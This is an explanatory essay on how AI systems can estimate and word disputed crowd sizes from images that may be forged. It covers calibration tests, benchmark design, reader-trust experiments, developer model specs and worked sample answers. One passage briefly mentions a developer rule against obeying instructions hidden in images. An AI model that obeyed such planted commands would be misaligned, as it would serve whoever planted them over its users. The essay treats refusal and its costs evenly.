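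The hallucination rate shows a model's tendency to guess rather than decline, but it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 60% confidence each time, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it answered the other 40 wrongly instead of declining. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero without answering anything correctly. An earlier version of the results page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

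The rate also leaves out the questions that a model gets right. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% correct. If such a model guessed on half of the remaining 21%, about 10.5% of all its responses would be wrong. A model with 40% correct and a rate of 20% would be wrong on 12%, so its users would receive more false answers despite its lower rate.

When a model can't answer a factual question, declining is often best. But nobody knows the exact size of a disputed crowd, so a model that declined whenever it was unsure would never help with such estimates. The useful answer is an honest range, and the AA-Omniscience rate doesn't measure whether a model can give one.

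### No true count to check against

When a crowd's size is disputed, researchers can't measure the coverage of a model's intervals by checking them against an expert's estimate. Suppose the model and the expert make independent errors of the same typical size, and the model's 90% intervals contain the true count 90% of the time. The difference between the two estimates is then typically about 1.4 times as large as the model's own error, and the expert's figure falls inside the model's interval only about 76% of the time, so the model would look overconfident because of the expert's errors.

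There are three practical substitutes, each with a weakness:

- **Ticketed events.** Gates record how many people entered. But a model may recognise the stadium and recall its capacity, and rows of seats are easier to estimate from than a crowded street.
- **Hand-labelled images.** These give only the number in the frame, and people in the distance may be impossible to separate. Models may also have seen well-known collections in training.
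- **Simulated crowds.** A program knows exactly how many people it drew, but the scenes may lack the smoke, flags and darkness of a real march.

Good results on any of these tests may not carry over to a political rally. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B answered 91% of the ordinary counting questions correctly, but only 20% of those on dense canvases. In the news forecasts, the intervals contained the true number less often as the numbers grew. Test photographs also don't come from people trying to mislead the counter. An AI system calibrated on stadium crowds should therefore assume its intervals for a disputed march are too narrow until evidence shows otherwise.

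### What a fair test would need

Researchers could start with several hundred ticketed events, photographed recently enough that the pictures aren't in any model's training data. Gate records would give the attendance, and volunteers would mark the visible people. With only 13 events, the measured coverage of a well-calibrated model would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for 400 events.

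Each event would then need four kinds of picture:

- a genuine photograph of it
- a genuine photograph of a different crowd, captioned as this event
- a photograph of it from which an editor has removed, or to which an editor has added, a known number of people
- a wholly generated picture with a known number of figures

The model would give a probability that the picture is a true record of the event, an interval for the number of people shown in it, and an interval for the attendance. It should also receive other evidence to fall back on, such as a forecast and the organisers' claim. The researchers would vary the share of false pictures so that a model could not succeed by always assuming the same share.

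These answers need separate scores. Suppose an editor adds 5,000 people to a photograph that shows all 2,000 people at an event. A model that reports 6,500 to 7,500 figures in the picture has counted well, and its interval score is 1,000. If it gives the same range for attendance, the score is 1,000 + 20 × 4,500 = 91,000. A combined score would hide that the model can count but relied on a false picture. The Brier score would suit the model's probability that the picture is genuine.

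The authenticity score should distinguish a model's skill at spotting fakes from a bias towards calling images real or fake. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, two-thirds of the portraits were AI-generated, but Claude Opus 4.8 called 87% of them AI. Llama 4 Maverick accepted almost every real photograph but caught only 9% of the portraits made by ChatGPT. Each question also needs several runs, because about a quarter of the verdicts across 19 models changed at least once over six runs, most of which used different example pictures. The fakes also have to come from current generators. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six models recognised AI-generated faces from Gemini 3 only 50.4% of the time on average, about as often as by guessing.

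Several existing tests use part of this design. Full Fact's trial used real disputed pictures but did not score numbers. *MIC* (2026) introduces 8,812 examples, each pairing a claim with an authentic image and an AI-generated version that contains one known inconsistency.

| Test | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Borszukovszki and colleagues | Intervals for counts from images | False pictures, and more than 13 images |
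| Farazi and colleagues | Hand-labelled crowds and false supplied counts | Intervals and false pictures |
| *MIC* | Matched authentic and generated images | Crowd counts and intervals |
| Wang and colleagues | Images that support or refute a claim, with scored explanations | Crowd counts and intervals |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Interval scores on 1,000 questions | Images and false evidence |

The test by Borszukovszki and colleagues comes closest on quantity, and those by Wang and colleagues and in *MIC* come closest on authenticity. Scholz and Weidmann's protest photographs could help researchers test both together, because they include genuine pictures and versions with larger and smaller crowds. If volunteers counted the visible people in both versions, researchers could show the same pictures to AI models and score their judgments of authenticity separately from their counts. Researchers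 would still need ticketed events to score estimates of attendance.

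## Wording an uncertain number for readers

A well-calibrated interval is useful only if the wording conveys it. Experiments suggest that most readers will not notice the uncertainty if an AI system calculates a range of 35,000 to 80,000 people but writes "around 60,000".

### Ranges and verbal hedges

Experts and journalists often assume that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption in five experiments with 5,780 participants. The paper studied facts that people could know in principle but know only roughly, and gave attendance at Trump's inauguration as an example.

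In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Only the verbal caveat lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

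The next table combines the four online experiments. It gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with a bare number.

| Outcome | Best guess with a range | Best guess with a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers thought the sentence implied more uncertainty than the range did, which could explain much of the lost trust, so these results do not prove that words are worse than digits in general. But a writer who knows the range and writes only "could be higher or lower" makes the estimate sound less certain than it is.

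Small differences in format also had an effect. The third experiment used an article about a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Giving the range alone or writing "±99,000" significantly lowered trust, but giving both the best guess and the range did not. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make the figure seem less certain. In the fourth experiment, on immigration, "around" did not make the figure seem less certain either, but the "±" format did not significantly lower trust. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but stated uncertainty affected them the same way it affected everyone else.

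The safest format is therefore a best guess followed by a range, as in "about 60,000 (35,000 to 80,000)". The range also needs context. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, participants' ratings of the number's uncertainty did not clearly change, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. An AI system can add a comparison, such as that even 80,000 is far below the organisers' claim.

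In the fifth of the 2020 experiments, 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Changing "3.9%" to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" raised perceived uncertainty by 0.19 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the number or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) describes a growing body of research with similar findings. But the numbers in the 2020 experiments came from official reports, not chatbots, and participants had no reason to suspect that the evidence was forged.

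### What users infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbot users have to judge an answer mostly by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

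When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that their wording did not pass on.

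In a second experiment, the explanations opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. However, participants did not answer more questions correctly. All the models tested are now old.

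The two sets of experiments measure success differently. Lower trust looks like a drawback when the number is an official statistic, but it is an improvement when a chatbot's answer is probably wrong. An AI system should aim for trust that matches its accuracy.

This suggests using a range for counting error and a plain sentence for doubt about authenticity, because a wider range can't express that doubt. Neither team tested an answer that contained both kinds of doubt.

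### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By default, a model should also approach questions objectively. It can adopt a perspective if a user asks for one, but not merely because it thinks the user would like that. Supporters and opponents of a march should therefore get the same range for its attendance.

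OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records an August update to the Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and a wrong caption is one such premise. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive"* reported that an earlier version had a rule called "Do not lie", which also covered "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding". A model that knew a picture was fake and reported only an accurate head count would break that rule.

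OpenAI (2025) told models not to follow instructions in images unless someone with authority allowed it. This rule protects a model from commands hidden in a picture, but not from mistaking a fake crowd for a real one.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and act, also calls for calibrated uncertainty. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

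General principles like these do not settle how to answer a question about a picture that may be forged. A model may faithfully report its count from an altered photograph, along with the margin of error, and still mislead the user about the event. To apply these principles correctly, the model must first identify the picture's origin as uncertain.

Worked examples could teach this better than another general rule. Mowshowitz argues that many of the new Spec's examples have answers too obvious to help in difficult cases. Models also don't always follow the rules. In an OpenAI evaluation, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with an earlier Spec, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the current one.

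### Incredible certitude and the disclosure rule

The economist Charles Manski, who developed the contamination bounds with Joel Horowitz, uses the term "incredible certitude" for conclusions that sound more certain than the evidence allows. He argues that stronger assumptions make answers more precise but less credible. People who believe a falsely precise figure have less reason to hedge their decisions or look for more evidence. Manski therefore recommends starting with what follows from weak, credible assumptions, then showing how much each further assumption narrows the answer.

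Suppose a map and a genuine photograph show that a crowd covers 20,000 square metres. The estimate of the crowd's size then depends on the density the analyst assumes.

| Assumed density (people per square metre) | Estimated crowd |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 4 | 10,000–80,000 |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 30,000–50,000 |
| Exactly 2 | 40,000 |

Every row uses the same photograph and map, so the extra precision of the single figure, 40,000, comes entirely from the assumption about density. If the photograph clearly shows a solid crowd, 30,000 to 50,000 is reasonable. An analyst who can't see the density should report the wider range.

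Watson and Yip want estimators to publish the area and density with every total so that readers can see such assumptions. They expect this to narrow the range of competing estimates and make them easier to compare. A reader who thinks a crowd was less dense than the estimator assumed can then multiply the same area by a lower density, rather than having to accept or reject the total as given.

They also suggest multiplying the lowest plausible area and density to get a lower limit for the crowd, and the highest to get an upper limit. If the area is between 18,000 and 22,000 square metres and the density is between 1.5 and 2.5 people per square metre, the crowd is between 27,000 and 55,000. Nobody has established how likely the true number is to fall in this range, so an AI system should not call it a 90% interval.

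For a march, an estimator should give the counting points, the counting times and the share added for people who missed a counting point. For a neural network's count, the estimator should say which photographs the network used, when they were taken, and how large its errors were on similar photographs.

### Three model answers

The opening of an answer should depend on what is known about the picture. Suppose first that a user sends genuine police photographs of the 1995 Million Man March and asks how many people attended. The organisers' figure in this answer comes from Watson and Yip.

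> About 500,000 people (400,000 to 600,000) were on the Mall when the police helicopter took these photographs. This assumes the crowd covered about 160,000 square metres, with 2.5 to 3.7 people per square metre. The range is a judgement and has not been tested. The photographs are genuine, and the main dispute is about how tightly people stood. The Park Service estimated 400,000. Researchers working for the broadcaster ABC estimated 837,000, but assumed an unusually tight crowd. The organisers claimed 1.5 to 2 million. The helicopter crew made no photographic run between 11:30 and 15:00, so the peak may have been higher. Photographs from that period could change the estimate.

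For a picture that nobody can verify yet, take an invented rally in a town square that ended an hour ago.

> The origin of this photograph is unconfirmed. A search found no earlier copy and no second view of the crowd, but few pictures of the rally are online yet. If the photograph shows the rally, about 12,000 people (9,000 to 15,000) were in the frame. This assumes the crowd covered roughly 6,000 square metres, at 1.5 to 2.5 people per square metre. If the photograph does not show the rally, the best available figure is the police estimate of 4,000 at 15:00, published without a method or margin of error. The organisers claim 40,000 and have not explained how they counted. A picture of the same scene by another photographer would make the estimate of 12,000 much more credible.

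The London picture from May 2026 needs a different answer, because it is known to be false.

> This picture does not show the march of 16 May 2026. It was already online in February and carries a watermark from Google's AI tools, so it can't be used to estimate attendance. Police estimated the crowd at about 60,000, using drone, helicopter and CCTV footage. They gave no areas, densities or margin of error, and did not say whether the figure was for peak or total attendance. A plausible but untested range is 35,000 to 80,000, based on how much estimates of the previous march differed. Aerial footage showed tens of thousands of people, not the "millions" the organisers claimed. An independent count from that footage could change the estimate.

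The Washington answer opens with a number because the pictures are not in doubt. The London answer opens with the false picture and then moves to the march, which the user asked about, because a user who reads only one sentence most needs to know not to share the picture as evidence.

For the town square, reporting 8,000, halfway between 4,000 and 12,000, would hide the real uncertainty, which is whether the photograph shows this crowd. So would "about 12,000, although crowd estimates are always uncertain", because that warning applies to every crowd and doesn't tell the user about the doubt over the photograph.

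In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised participants' confidence. All three answers are about as long as those explanations, so some users may trust them more just because they contain a lot of detail. A system could reduce this risk by giving the estimate, the range and the main doubt first, and the rest on request. If it shortens the answer, it should keep the doubt about authenticity, because the number may depend on whether the evidence is real.

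### Three objections

The unemployment range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly reduce trust when readers also saw the best guess, even though its upper end was more than twelve times the lower. A user who asks for a number and gets "35,000 to 80,000" may still suspect the system of avoiding the question, but false precision can reduce trust too. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warned that reporting very uncertain estimates as absolutes may cause resentment if people later feel misled. No wording can make a very wide range precise, so the system should explain what the range rules out and admit when it does not answer the user's question.

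People who want to deny a real event may also quote the system's doubts. This is a serious risk because, in the liar's dividend experiments, vague appeals to uncertainty could help a politician dismiss a true story. The best protection is to say exactly what is in doubt. For Harris's Detroit rally, a system could write: "Several news organisations filmed a large crowd. The figure of 15,000 comes from the campaign, and no independent count is available." Someone could still quote only the second sentence, but it concerns the crowd's size and doesn't support the claim that there was no crowd.

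A system should also avoid raising doubts that apply to almost every image, such as "AI could have generated this photograph." That sentence doesn't help the user judge a particular photograph, and a denier can quote it. The system should instead report what it checked and what it found. Hiding a real doubt would be worse, because a denier who later exposed it could use the omission to discredit the rest of the evidence.

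Readers who see both sides' figures may assume that the two are equally well supported and settle on the midpoint. In Hong Kong, the midpoint was above the university's estimate in every year compared. The system should still report the claims, since many users ask about a crowd because they have seen a claim about its size. It should give its own estimate first, then say who made each claim, what interest they had and how they counted. If a figure is physically impossible, the system should say so and not present it as one side of a debate. In the experiments described here, readers did not see rival figures side by side, so how well this works is unknown.

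### When to decline

An AI system should refuse to estimate attendance from a picture that it knows is false, but it can still use other evidence, as in the London answer. If the user wants to know how many figures an AI-generated picture contains, the system can count them, as long as it makes clear that they are not people at an event.

An AI system is right to decline to give an attendance figure when no usable evidence remains, for example when it has only a forged picture and an unexplained claim from one side, or when it can't establish that the event took place. Any number it gave would be a guess, and people might repeat it as an independent estimate. If it is unclear whether the user means peak or total attendance, the system can ask, but it should give what it already knows when it asks.

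Even when a system can't estimate a number, it can often rule out some values. Suppose organisers claim that 100,000 people stood together in a square of 10,000 square metres, and the only photograph is fake. At four people per square metre, which is very dense, the square would hold 40,000. The system could answer, "There is no reliable estimate of this crowd, but 100,000 people could not have stood in the square at once." This limit applies to the number present at one time, not to the day's total.

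Declining to give a number can harm readers even when it prevents a wrong answer, because the only numbers left may come from interested parties. After the National Park Service stopped counting crowds in Washington, people kept arguing about crowd sizes without an official estimate. A test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals doesn't measure this harm.

A range can be useful even when it doesn't settle the exact question. From the earlier bounds of 36,000 to 63,000, readers can't tell whether more than 50,000 people came, but they can reject a claim of 200,000.
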